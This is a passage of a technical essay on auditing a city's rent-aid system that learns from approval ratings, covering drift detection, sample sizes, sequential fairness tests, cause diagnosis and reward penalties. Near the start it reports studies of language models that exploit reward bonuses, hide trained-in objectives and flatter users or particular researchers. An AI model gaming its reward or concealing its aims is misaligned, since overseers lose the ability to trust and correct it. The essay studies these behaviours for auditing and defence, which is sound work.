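The comparison by Wang, Hao and colleagues is more relevant, because it used rewards that favoured things like self-praise. They gave several detectors the training records of six runs in which the model had learned to exploit the bonus. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed three runs. An automated agent compared early answers with late ones, then narrowed down where they had changed. It found the problem in all six runs and dated it to within 20 steps on average. A single flattering answer may look normal, and the shift becomes visible only over time.

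The same experiment suggests which flaws a system will exploit first. In the six runs, the model tended to discover a rewarded feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers. If this holds for a city's system, the earliest drift may look like good practice.

Other researchers look for hidden objectives in finished models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. Another language model questioned each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which generated many varied text openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. On the hardest models to audit, no tool improved the result by more than about 2 percentage points.

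Two of the behaviours resemble the problems in this section. One set of models deferred to users who were wrong. The investigator identified this in 17 of 64 runs by conversation alone, and in 41 when it had summaries of longer test conversations. Other models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this until a tool made the model write messages as the user, which revealed whom it had learned to expect. The study's researchers had planted these behaviours, and they caution that real ones may be more diffuse and harder to find. They also used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, and a stronger one might do better.

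Some methods need access to a model's internal workings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that simple measurements of a model's internal activity can reveal reward hacking, and that operators can use them to adjust the model only when a measurement passes a threshold. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) instead trains models to report their hidden objectives when asked.

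A rent-aid system that adds up points has no internal activity to measure and can't be questioned about its objectives. The city doesn't need these checks, because it can read every rule and run it on any application. Neither the rules nor a detector can show how many refused households were in need. If the city uses a language model to summarise applications or write letters, the newer methods could help it check that model. The city can also borrow two practices from those methods for the points system by comparing versions over time and trying a wide variety of inputs.

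Deng and colleagues studied models learning to write code and found that the point at which detectable reward hacking took over varied a lot, even between repeated runs of the same training plan. One clean trial run is therefore a poor basis for deciding when to start checking.

### Ranking the indicators

The city can test paired cases and compare versions on the day of every update, then use the results to decide where to audit more heavily. It should keep auditing at random even when those results look good. The table ranks the indicators from hardest to easiest to game, and its ratings are rough judgements for an office like the city's.

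| Indicator | Cost | Speed | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap in the audit sample, against measured approval | High | A month or more | High, if reviewers are independent |
| Harm concentrated in a few households | High | Several months | Fairly high, for characteristics the city records |
| Disagreement with the reference version, by group and direction | Low | Same day | Fairly high, if the launch version stays the reference |
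| Informed reviewers against the public | Medium to high | Weeks | Medium, since reviewers can share a bias |
| Paired test cases | Low | Same day | Medium, since other details can stand in for group |
| Approval after the consequences, against approval at the time | Medium | Six months or more | Medium, since people may never learn of a mistake |
| Approval by group, corrected for non-response | Low to medium | A month | Low, since better letters can raise it |
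| Overrides by direction and group | Low | A month | Low, since staff and system can share a bias |
| Explanations that change while decisions don't | Low | Same day | Low, since honest reasons can accompany unfair decisions |

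## Deciding whether a gap is real and what caused it

An audit sample is hard to game, but it gives only an estimate, and chance alone can produce a small gap. Suppose 40 grants a month have moved from B to A. The missed-need rates are now 19% in A and 24% in B, so the gap is 5 points, which is 2 over the limit. Measured approval has risen by only 0.4 points, and the survey's margin of error is about 2 points. To detect such a small rise reliably, the city would need about 150,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it, but it gets only 1,700 a month.

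### How many households to check

If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two missed-need rates, the number of households in need that reviewers have to check in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_B - p_A)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. With rates of 19% and 24%, the formula gives about 1,050 households per group, slightly more than the 1,000 in need in group B each month. With 300 grants moved and a gap of 37.5 points, 20 households per group would be enough.

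The formula tests for any gap, but the city has promised only to keep the gap within 3 points. To prove a breach, the city has to show that the gap is larger than 3 points, which takes far more data when the true gap is only slightly over that limit.

| Grants moved | True gap | Households per group to show any gap | Households per group to show a gap above 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 points | 1,050 | 5,200 |
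| 100 | 12.5 points | 180 | 240 |
| 300 | 37.5 points | 20 | 20 |

The last column uses a one-sided test, which looks only for harm to B. In the first row, the city would have to spend more than five months checking every B household in need to prove a breach. It can sensibly start investigating when there is good evidence of any gap and declare a breach later.

The city can reduce the work by sampling only refusals, because it already knows how many grants it gave and, in this example, they all went to households in need. About 580 random refusals from each group would be enough to detect the 5-point gap in a single month's decisions.

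Using the reference version saves reviewers even more work. If the city runs it on the same month's applications, its decisions will differ from the live system's for only 80 households, so reviewers can check them all. The live system denied grants to 40 of these households in B and gave grants to the other 40 in A. If all 80 are in need, the live system has raised B's missed-need rate by 4 points and lowered A's by 1. To calculate these changes, the city needs to know roughly how many households in each group are in need, but a 10% error in B's total would change the 4 points by less than half a point.

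The comparison also works if many harmless changes hide the shift. Suppose 200 grants went to different recipients, with a net move of 40 from group B to group A. If the changes were unrelated to group, the net move would typically be about 8 in either direction, so 40 is very unlikely to be chance. But the comparison can't reveal a gap that both versions share, so the city still needs its random audit.

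### Repeated checks and false alarms

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If the system is fair and the city tests a new sample every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. If the city instead tests all the data it has collected so far every month, the chance falls to about 20%, still four times the intended rate.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish between a monitor that is probably right at any single moment and one that is probably right at all moments together. A monitor with only the first guarantee will almost certainly make a mistake at some point if it runs forever.

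In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) repeated an ordinary statistical test on each new batch of data about loans, incomes and health insurance, and got far more false alarms than the test was supposed to allow. One correction is to permit a false-alarm rate of 2.5% at the first check and halve it at each later check, so that the total never exceeds 5%. By the twelfth monthly check, however, the permitted rate is about 0.001%, and the city would probably miss a moderate gap that opened late in the year. In the paper's experiments, this correction was usually slower to detect unfairness than a method designed for continuous checking.

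### Testing by betting

That method treats the audit as a series of bets. Imagine a sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. If it is fair, she can't expect to make money, so if she becomes rich, the system is probably unfair. For rent aid, with a 3-point tolerance, the procedure would be:

1. Open two pots of imaginary money, each starting at 1. One bets that B's missed-need rate is more than 3 points above A's, and the other bets the reverse.
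2. Choose a stake $\lambda$ between 0 and ½ for each pot, using only the results so far.
3. Draw one household in need at random from each group and record whether the system refused it. Let $b$ be 1 if it refused the B household and 0 if it didn't, and let $a$ be the same for the A household.
4. Multiply the first pot by $1 + \lambda(b - a - 0.03)$ and the second by $1 + \lambda(a - b - 0.03)$.
5. Raise the alarm if either pot reaches 40. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

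With a stake of ½, the first pot grows by 48.5% if the system refused only the B household and shrinks by 51.5% if it refused only the A household. If it made the same decision for both, the pot shrinks by 1.5%.

When the true gap is within 3 points, neither pot grows on average, whatever stakes the city chooses. By Ville's inequality, each pot then has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. With two pots, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the city checks.

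The stakes must not be negative. Chugg and colleagues' formula for the tolerance version allows negative stakes, but they would break the guarantee. If the true gap were zero, a stake of −½ would make a pot grow by 1.5% per pair on average, so a fair system would eventually set off the alarm.

Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each result. They also cover groups that arrive at different rates. A has four times as many households as B, so the city can wait for each new B result and compare it with the average of the A results since the previous B result.

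With one household from each group per bet and the best possible stakes, the alarm would typically come after about 30 pairs for the 37.5-point gap and about 6,200 pairs for the 5-point gap. In practice it would take longer, because the city has to learn which stakes work. An alarm shows that the gap was above 3 points at some time during the audit, but the gap may have fallen since. The test may also miss a gap that opens briefly and closes again.

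Sequential methods other than betting can also be slow to detect a small gap. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested one that can conclude that a system complies, that it breaches its limit, or neither. The paper used the same criterion as the rent-aid objective, with a tolerance of 5 points, to audit two models that predict people's incomes. The true gaps were 7.5 and 8.2 points. Each audit could use up to 3,362 people and was run 20 times, with the people in a different order each time. The method correctly found a breach in 20% of runs for one model and 30% for the other, and reached no conclusion in the rest.

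A simpler test that used all 3,362 people at once was right every time. But the researchers had calculated the true gaps from the same people, so the test could hardly have been wrong. A city whose gap is near its limit should expect some audits to be inconclusive and should report them as inconclusive rather than as passes.

A city may want a running estimate instead of an alarm. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that give a range for the fairness gap after each new observation. The range narrows as data accumulate, and a wider version is valid across all updates simultaneously. Each update took less than a millisecond, so in rent aid nearly all the delay would come from the reviewers. But the method relies on the probabilities behind the decisions staying the same, which isn't true of a system that the city keeps retraining.

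### Small groups and many comparisons

Suppose the city also wants to check the 100 B households in need that apply on paper each month. Even if it checked all of them and knew that the missed-need rate elsewhere was exactly 20%, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more from one month's data. To detect a smaller gap, it would have to combine several months of data, and the refused households would go without help in the meantime. With groups this small, the city may do better to read the refused applications and look for a shared reason.

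Checking many groups creates the opposite problem, false alarms. Eleven groups make 55 pairs to test. Chugg and colleagues point out that the city could put the groups in a row and compare only neighbours, which takes ten tests. If every neighbouring pair is equal, all the groups are equal.

This shortcut fails when the objective has a tolerance. If each group were 2 points worse off than the one before it, no neighbouring pair would break a 3-point limit, but the first and last groups would be 20 points apart. The city would have to compare all 55 pairs in both directions, which requires 110 pots, and raise the alarm only when a pot reached 2,200 instead of 40. Because a winning pot grows exponentially, reaching 2,200 takes only about twice as long as reaching 40.

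### Gaps that open without an approval reward

Even a gap that is clearly real may have nothing to do with approval. The applicants may have changed, reviewers may have started judging need differently, or staff may have edited the rules.

Much can change around a medical model while the model itself stays the same. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of death after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland, the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8% between 2001 and 2011, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%.

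Errors like these can affect some groups more than others. Davis, Dorn and colleagues studied 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals in *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025). They used data from 2013 to train models, with no reward for approval, to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They then tested the models on every quarter from 2014 to 2023, leaving one copy of each unchanged and recalibrating another whenever its overall predictions became too inaccurate.

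The accuracy gaps between groups changed even in the untouched copies. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white patients. All three models started out more accurate for women than for men, and that gap widened. If the hospitals had begun training the models on patient ratings in 2014, they could easily have blamed the ratings for these changes.

Updating the models had mixed effects. It brought the accuracy gap between men and women almost back to its original size for hospital returns and slowed its growth for deaths. For pneumonia, it made no detectable difference. (In their discussion, Davis and colleagues write that updating did reduce this gap somewhat, but their statistical test doesn't support that.)

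On a different measure, how well predicted risks matched actual outcomes, the pneumonia model's gap between men and women instead narrowed over time because the predictions became worse for men. Updating the model helped men more than women, so the gap in later years was wider than it would have been without the update. An operator who sees a gap narrow should therefore check whether results improved for one group or worsened for the other.

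Davis and colleagues compared only Black and white patients by race because even this study had too few patients in other racial groups. They also made many comparisons without formally correcting for their number, though they tried to compensate by using a significance threshold of 1% instead of 5%.

The reversed bias in Amsterdam's welfare pilot is harder to explain. The adjusted model, which also had no approval reward, wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often.

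One possible cause is the training data. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labelled as worth investigating, whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model's cut-off for flagging was therefore too low. That could explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias reversed. The applicants may also have changed between the city's test, which used applications from 2021 and early 2022, and the pilot in 2023.

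The way staff judged applications may have mattered too. Before the pilot, caseworkers had wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which carries MIT Technology Review's account of the project. This matches the pilot's results, but the match could be a coincidence.

Part of the reversal could be due to chance. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot and was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the difference would be 4.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

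Comparing the model with caseworkers during the pilot could have helped, but accounts differ on whether this happened. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the old screening, while the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications. Lighthouse Reports found the decline in performance "difficult to attribute", even though it had results for the model before and after the adjustment and for three sets of applications.

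### Telling the causes apart

The city can distinguish the four explanations better if it runs different versions of the system on both old and new applications.

| Cause of the gap | Launch version on current applications | Current version on launch applications | Version without the approval reward on current applications | Old files judged again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed population | Gap | No gap | Gap | Same judgements |
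| Changed judgements of need | Gap | No gap | Gap | Different judgements |
| Staff edits | No gap | Gap | Gap | Same judgements |
| Approval reward | No gap | Gap | No gap | Same judgements |

These patterns assume a single cause, but a gap can have more than one. If the launch version shows a 2-point gap on current applications and the live system shows a 5-point gap, about 2 points probably come from the applicants or the judgements and 3 from changes to the system.

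**Replaying old cases.** The city runs the current version on the applications from the launch month, with the original judgements of need. If the gap appears there, a change in applicants can't explain it. This test works only if the old cases were kept out of later training and the city uses the data it saved when the households applied. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that a model's performance can change between research data and live use because the inputs are coded differently or arrive at different times.

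Replaying applications from the launch month can miss a problem that affects only new kinds of application. If the city started accepting applications by phone after that month, for example, the replay won't show how the system treats them.

**Judging old files again.** The city mixes some files from the launch month, unmarked, into the reviewers' current work to see whether their judgement has changed. At launch, reviewers would have found 200 households in need among B's 1,200 refusals. If they now found 253 in the same files, B's missed-need rate would rise from 20% to 24% even though no decision had changed. A similar change in their judgements of A would cancel out much of the gap, so the city has to compare the two groups.

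**Undoing staff edits.** The city can reverse each edit separately and rerun the system. It should also test combinations, because edits that are harmless alone may cause a gap together. Five edits produce 32 combinations, which a computer can run quickly if the system is a points table.

**Training without the approval reward.** The city repeats every update since launch with the weight on approval set to zero. The other rewards should keep their original weights, because increasing the weight on fairness to compensate would test two changes at once.

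Training involves some randomness, so one run with the approval reward and one without aren't enough to show whether the reward caused the gap. Suppose the city trains five systems with the reward and five without, and each system trained with it has a larger gap than any trained without it. If the reward made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 252.

Operators could also do a set of training runs with the same approval ratings shuffled randomly among the decisions. If the gap appears in these runs too, the extra training probably caused it, rather than what people approved of.

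All of these versions run in the background, so they can't influence who applies. This matters because a system's decisions can change the population it serves. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose loans to people likely to default lower the average credit score of a disadvantaged group. The paper's monitor can track such changes, but only if its operator knows how much each decision and its outcome shift the average. A city is unlikely to know how much a wrongful refusal increases a family's need the following month.

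If the approval reward led to those refusals, the background test would wrongly attribute part of the reward's effect to a changed population. The city could avoid this by randomly assigning neighbourhoods to live systems with and without the reward. But detecting a 5-point difference between the systems' gaps would take more than 4,000 B households in need if the city assigned households individually, and even more if it assigned whole neighbourhoods. The city would also have to use a system it already suspects of being unfair, so background runs are usually the better choice.

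**Varying the reward's weight.** The city can also train versions with half and with twice the current weight on approval. If rewarding approval causes the gap, the gap should usually grow with the weight, as the fall in helpfulness did in Meta's experiment with hearts. The population, reviewers and staff edits are the same in every version, so they can't produce this pattern.

But a gap that stays flat doesn't rule out the reward as the cause. In the earlier worked cases, the harm appeared only once the pressure was strong enough, so the city should test several weights close to the one it uses, as well as some above it.

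If approval influences the system only through staff edits, the city has no weight to vary. It can instead sort the recorded edits by reason and replay the launch month twice, once with only the edits staff made in response to complaints, ratings or overrides, and once with only the rest. If only the first replay produces a gap, pressure for approval is the likely cause, provided that staff recorded their reasons honestly.

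## Correcting the reward and changing the objective after deployment

Tracing a gap to its cause can take months. If 40 grants a month have moved from B to A, then in each of those months the system refuses another 40 applications in B that the launch version would have granted. The city should therefore limit the harm first and repair the system once it understands the cause.

### Containing the harm

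Freezing the system means stopping staff edits as well as training. The city can keep collecting ratings, which may reveal other problems, but shouldn't train on them. It also needs to save the current version and its logs, or investigators won't be able to rerun the decisions they want to explain.

Next, the city can roll back to the launch version, or to the latest version that passed an audit. It should first test that version on the current month's applications, because if the applicants have changed, the old version may have a gap too. OpenAI restored its previous version of ChatGPT in about a day, but a city that hasn't run its launch version for a year may find that the old version can't read the current application form. The city would discover this early if it ran the reference version in the background every month.

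A rollback is easy to reverse and, in this example, lowers measured approval by only 0.4 points. The city can therefore roll back on weaker evidence than it would need to declare a breach.

Then it has to find the households it wrongly refused. If the shift lasted six months, running the launch version on those months' applications would identify about 240 B households that the launch version would have funded. That version would have refused other B households in need, so this list covers only people harmed by the drift. Reviewers should start with the families closest to eviction.

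The city shouldn't take money back from the 240 A households that got those grants, since they were in need too. If it pays for the reopened cases out of one month's 4,000 grants, 3,760 remain and the missed-need rate among that month's applicants rises from 20% to 24.8%. Spreading the cost over six months limits the rise to 20.8% but makes some of the refused families wait even longer. Paying for the reopened cases from a separate fund would avoid both problems.

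### Reweighting and penalties

The simplest repair is to stop training on approval. The rent-aid system would lose little, because approval among all households in need is 78% however the system divides the grants, so the ratings contain no information about who should get them. The city could still read the ratings to find late payments and confusing forms. An operator whose users notice mistakes that nobody else checks for would lose more, and might prefer to keep approval in the reward and correct it.

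One correction is to weight the survey answers for non-response, so that moving a grant from B to A adds as much approval in A as it removes in B. This removes the incentive to tilt toward A, but the reward is then the same for a fair split and an unfair one. If the city also rewards quick decisions, and applications from A are slightly quicker to process, that alone could bring the tilt back.

Weighting by group alone can also preserve part of the gain. If 15% of B households given a grant answer but only 5% of those refused one do, moving 300 grants still raises weighted approval from 79.5% to 81.0%, about half the original gain.

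A penalty on the gap gives the system a reason to be fair. Moving 300 grants raises measured approval by 3.18 points and widens the gap by 37.5 points, or

$$\frac{3.18}{37.5} \approx 0.085$$

approval points per point of gap. Both effects grow in proportion to the number of grants, so the break-even figure is the same for any number. With a smaller penalty the system gains by tilting as far as it can, and with a larger one it scores best with an even split.

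The city should penalise the whole gap, not just the part above 3 points. Otherwise the system earns the most reward by moving 24 grants and stopping at the 3-point limit, where about half of all audits would measure a gap above 3 points by chance.

The break-even figure can also change. If the response rate in B fell from 10% to 5%, the figure would rise to 0.102, and a penalty of 0.09 would stop working even though nobody had changed the system. If the training data show only half of any widening in the gap, the penalty has to be twice as large. A city could set the penalty at 0.2 or more and recalculate the break-even figure before each update.

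A penalty on the gap alone has a more serious flaw, because the system can close the gap by treating A worse. With missed-need rates of 19% and 24%, it could refuse another 200 households in A, leave the money unspent, and report a gap of zero. The city has to require that all 4,000 grants still go to households in need.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

Shapira and colleagues work out how small a penalty can be if the operator only wants to stop training from making a bad behaviour more common. If the system's allocations are either tilted or not, the penalty on each tilted one is

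$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among tilted allocations before training and $m_0$ is the same average among the others. Of all the systems that meet the condition, the corrected one is the closest, by KL distance, to what training on approval would have produced. The operator therefore keeps as much as possible of whatever else approval was teaching.

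When every tilted allocation earns 0.81 and every even one earns 0.78, the required penalty is 0.03 at any pressure. When a few tilted allocations are extremely popular, the required penalty changes with the pressure. In the earlier example, where 1% of tilted allocations earned 0.90 and the rest earned 0.76, no penalty is needed at a pressure of 20, but a penalty of 0.074 is needed at a pressure of 100.

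The correction keeps the share of tilted allocations at its original 10%, but no lower. It also treats all tilts as equal, regardless of size. At a pressure of 100, nearly all the remaining tilted allocations are the popular kind. If those move 600 grants while the others move 300, the average tilt almost doubles even though the share of tilted allocations hasn't changed.

Shapira and colleagues note that calculating a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical and suggest using one penalty for all of them. A single penalty keeps the behaviour constant only on average. Suppose a tilt earns 0.06 more approval in half of the months and nothing extra in the rest. At a pressure of 20, a single penalty of 0.037 keeps the average share of tilted allocations at 10%, but the share is 15% in the months when a tilt earns extra approval and 5% in the others.

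They haven't tested their minimal correction on a trained model, and they warn that any practical detector makes mistakes, which a system may learn to exploit. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made a model less sycophantic, so penalties of this general kind can work.

### Hard constraints

With a penalty, enough approval can outweigh unfairness. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that some requirements should be constraints instead, so that a helpful answer doesn't excuse a privacy violation, for example. For rent aid, the city would have the system trained to maximise approval while keeping its gap within the limit.

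Training usually enforces a constraint through a penalty that adjusts automatically. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) explains that standard methods alternate between improving the system under the current penalty and updating the penalty, which rises when the constraint is violated and falls when it is met. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the penalty first rose because the model's harm score was over the limit, then fell once the score was under it. Choosing the limit still involves a trade-off, since loosening it made the model more helpful but less harmless.

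*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives an example of how closely training can meet a constraint. Its system chose between two candidate responses, aiming for safety while keeping average helpfulness above a floor. Before training, the system fell short of the floor by 0.24. After training, the shortfall was 0.0006, and on about 7,000 test cases the average met the floor. The safety score also improved. But learned models produced both scores, so the experiment doesn't establish that people would have found the responses helpful.

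Self-adjusting penalties can also satisfy a constraint in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose that each month the rent-aid system picks either an even split or one that moves 300 grants, whichever scores higher. The penalty starts at zero, rises by 0.001 for each point by which the gap exceeds 3, and falls by 0.001 for each point below that. The system moves the grants for three months, until the penalty reaches 0.104. It then splits them evenly while the penalty falls by 0.003 a month. After seven months the penalty is below the break-even figure, and the system moves the grants again. In the long run, it does this in 8% of months, or about one a year. The average gap is exactly 3 points, which satisfies the constraint, but in each month that the system moves the grants, half of B's households in need go without help.

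Real training makes smaller adjustments and limits how far the system can move, which should reduce the swings, but delays can still cause problems. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that the penalties in one earlier method stayed high for too long after the system had met its constraints, and were slow to rise again. The city should apply its limit to each month and test every version before release instead of assuming that training has met the constraint.

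Seldonian algorithms build such a test into the method. The operator states a limit and an acceptable probability of breaking it, and the algorithm returns a system only if it has enough evidence. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), which sets out the framework, traces it to earlier work on digital marketing, where the only constraint was that a new system should probably perform better. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the idea to language models:

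1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Train a candidate on the first part, under a limit stricter than the real one.
3. Estimate the candidate's harm on the second part, adding a margin for error.
4. Return the candidate if even this pessimistic estimate is within the limit. Otherwise report "No Solution Found", in which case the operator can keep the existing system.

The method was set to allow a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model, and it returned none in 30 trials. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 straight successes would occur only 4% of the time, so the method probably stayed within that limit. But every candidate model passed the safety test, so the trials never showed the method rejecting an unsafe one. In a second experiment with five increasingly strict limits, the new method met all five, while an older constrained method called Safe RLHF broke the two strictest. Each result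 in the second experiment comes from a single run.

The guarantee covers harm as a learned model scores it, and it assumes that users' prompts don't change after training. In rent aid, prompts could change whenever rents rise or a factory closes.

Proving that a system is within its limit also takes a lot of data. If the repaired system had no gap, reviewers would have to check about 2,200 households in need per group to have an 80% chance of showing that B's missed-need rate is no more than 3 points above A's. For B, that is more than two months of applications. If the true gap were 2 points, they would need about 20,000 households per group. A city that insisted on such proof might get "No Solution Found" for every new version, so it has to make sure its fallback version is acceptable.

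*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it produces but can't control one that another algorithm has already trained. This is also a problem for a city that buys its system from a vendor, but the city could still run the same final test on that system and refuse any update that fails it.

### Rewards that protect the smaller group

An operator can change how the reward combines people's ratings instead of limiting the gap. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) learns a separate reward for each group and repeatedly trains the system to do better for whichever group is currently worst off. If nobody has labelled the groups, the method groups raters by their preferences.

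Experiments showed how an ordinary reward model neglects a minority of raters. When two groups of raters were the same size, the model predicted the second group's preferences correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, the figure fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. In one set of tests, judged by the minority's standards, a system trained on the unbalanced data beat the untrained model in 45% of comparisons, while the MaxMin system beat it in 60%. By the majority's standards, the MaxMin system also did slightly better, winning 57.5% against 55%.

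The comparison may make the new method look better than it is, because Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained it on groups of equal size. An ordinary reward trained on equal groups won 52% of the time by the second group's standards. GPT-4 served as both the raters and the judges, and with only 50 test questions, the margin of error on each figure is about 14 points.

Sorting raters by preference wouldn't separate groups A and B, since both want rent aid. But the city knows who belongs to each group, and it could reward the system for raising the lower of the two approval rates. This works well in the basic example, where moving grants to A lowers approval in B, so the reward favors keeping the split even.

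Equalising approval works less well if the groups rate differently for other reasons. Suppose a badly translated form makes B households 5 points less likely to approve, whether or not they receive a grant. The system can then equalise approval only by moving 67 grants from A to B. The missed-need rates become 21.7% in A and 13.3% in B, a gap of 8.3 points against A. If A households instead learned that complaining brings in grants and rated every decision 5 points lower, the system would open a gap of the same size against B.

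Researchers are working on ways to discourage this kind of gaming. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a training method that limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes another, Median-of-MLEs, in which raters gain little by lying.

Most of this work is recent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the research linking these methods to voting theory is still in preprint. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* used controlled data, changed only how the system learned its reward, and left the effects in live use to later research. For rent aid, penalizing the missed-need gap directly is probably safer than rewarding equal approval, because it targets what the city promised.

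### Waiting for the consequences

An operator can also change when people give their ratings. *RLHS* compared a chatbot trained on immediate ratings with one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. In its study, 200 participants had to buy a product that met a given requirement, such as an 8K screen, and relied on a chatbot for information. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the product met the requirement.

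| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots were almost equally popular at first, so a survey then could not have distinguished them. The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user, and the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. But the purchases were hypothetical, and *RLHS* notes that a simple simulation may not capture longer chains of events.

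Delayed ratings would stop the rent-aid system from getting higher ratings by sending misleading letters, but they wouldn't fix unequal response rates. A city that updates its system every month would also release several more versions before it saw the consequences of the first. Simulated outcomes would be faster, but they depend on what happens to households that are refused aid, which the city doesn't know.

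An operator can constrain the later consequences of decisions instead of including them in the reward. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a Seldonian method that uses historical records to limit differences in how decisions affect people later. With good enough records, the city could use it to limit the difference between the groups' homelessness rates a year after a decision.

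### When the objective itself is wrong

Low approval is sometimes a sign that the objective is wrong. For example, the missed-need rate ignores urgency, and residents may reasonably object to that. Zhou and colleagues argue that disagreement among raters can reflect expertise or a real conflict of values as well as noise, and that operators should revise metrics that fail. A city that never revised its metrics could keep meeting an objective that few people support.

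But an operator can use the same argument to excuse drift. ICE edited its detention tool partly to match supervisors' decisions, without evidence that those decisions were right. Similarly, a city with a 5-point gap could announce that residents accept gaps of up to 6 points.

Operators can compare the proposals by checking which systems would pass under each proposal. Suppose that 30% of A's households in need and 50% of B's face eviction within weeks. A version that serves all the households facing eviction first uses 1,700 grants on them, then distributes the other 2,300 at equal rates in A and B among the remaining 3,300 households in need. Its missed-need rates are 21.2% in A and 15.2% in B. The launch version and the drifted version ignore urgency.

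| System | Gap | Current limit, 3 points | Wider limit, 6 points | 3-point limit at each level of urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch version | 0 points | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 40 grants moved to A | 5 points against B | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Most urgent first | 6.1 points against A | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The drifted system would pass unchanged under the wider limit but fail under the objective that compares equally urgent households, so the city couldn't use that objective to excuse the 40 moved grants. A new objective that happens to fit the current system deserves suspicion, though this doesn't prove that the second proposal is right.

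The last row also shows that a change made for good reasons can violate the old objective. The city would have to tell A households openly that more of them will go without help, and explain why.

### A procedure for re-specification

The procedure below assumes the city has already contained any breach, so it isn't choosing a new objective under pressure to make the old figures look better.

1. **Proposal.** Anyone can propose a change, including staff, applicants and the outside auditor. The proposal names the measure, the groups, the tolerance and the problem with the current objective.
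2. **Evidence.** The office publishes how the launch version, the current version and the proposed one perform on both the old and the new objective. If it cites approval, it reports response rates and results by group.
3. **Hearing.** The city contacts a random sample of refused B households, by phone or in person. It also hears from any other group that would lose grants, and answers their objections in writing.
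4. **Decision.** The city council decides, not the team that runs the system or anyone whose bonus depends on approval. Councillors can pander to the majority too, so an independent body should first confirm that the change is lawful and that the evidence is accurate.
5. **Publication.** The city publishes the decision, the reasons, the votes and the date from which the new objective applies.
6. **Parallel measurement.** For at least six months, the city reports both measures. This adds little work if reviewers record the urgency of each case while they judge need.
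7. **New reference version.** The city freezes the newly approved system and keeps the original one as well. Otherwise, tolerances of 4, 5 and 6 points could each look like a small step from the last.

Technical staff can make changes to the reward that leave the objective alone, such as a larger penalty on the gap, as long as they record the reason and the auditor can see the record. A proposal to add a new approval reward should go to the council, because the reward can change who gets grants even if the objective stays the same.

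This process may take half a year, during which the city has to keep following an objective it may already believe is wrong. The city could fund urgent cases separately in the meantime, as long as it reports those grants.

### Release and monitoring after the change

The city can release a repair in stages to limit the damage if the repair is bad. The city would give the new version a random tenth of the applications and a tenth of the grants, and the launch version would handle the rest. Small gaps are hard to detect when a stage covers so few applications, even if reviewers check every B household in need and an equal number of A households in need.

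| Share of applications | B households in need per month | Smallest gap that one month's audit reliably detects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 17 points |
| 50% | 500 | 7 points |
| 100% | 1,000 | 5 points |

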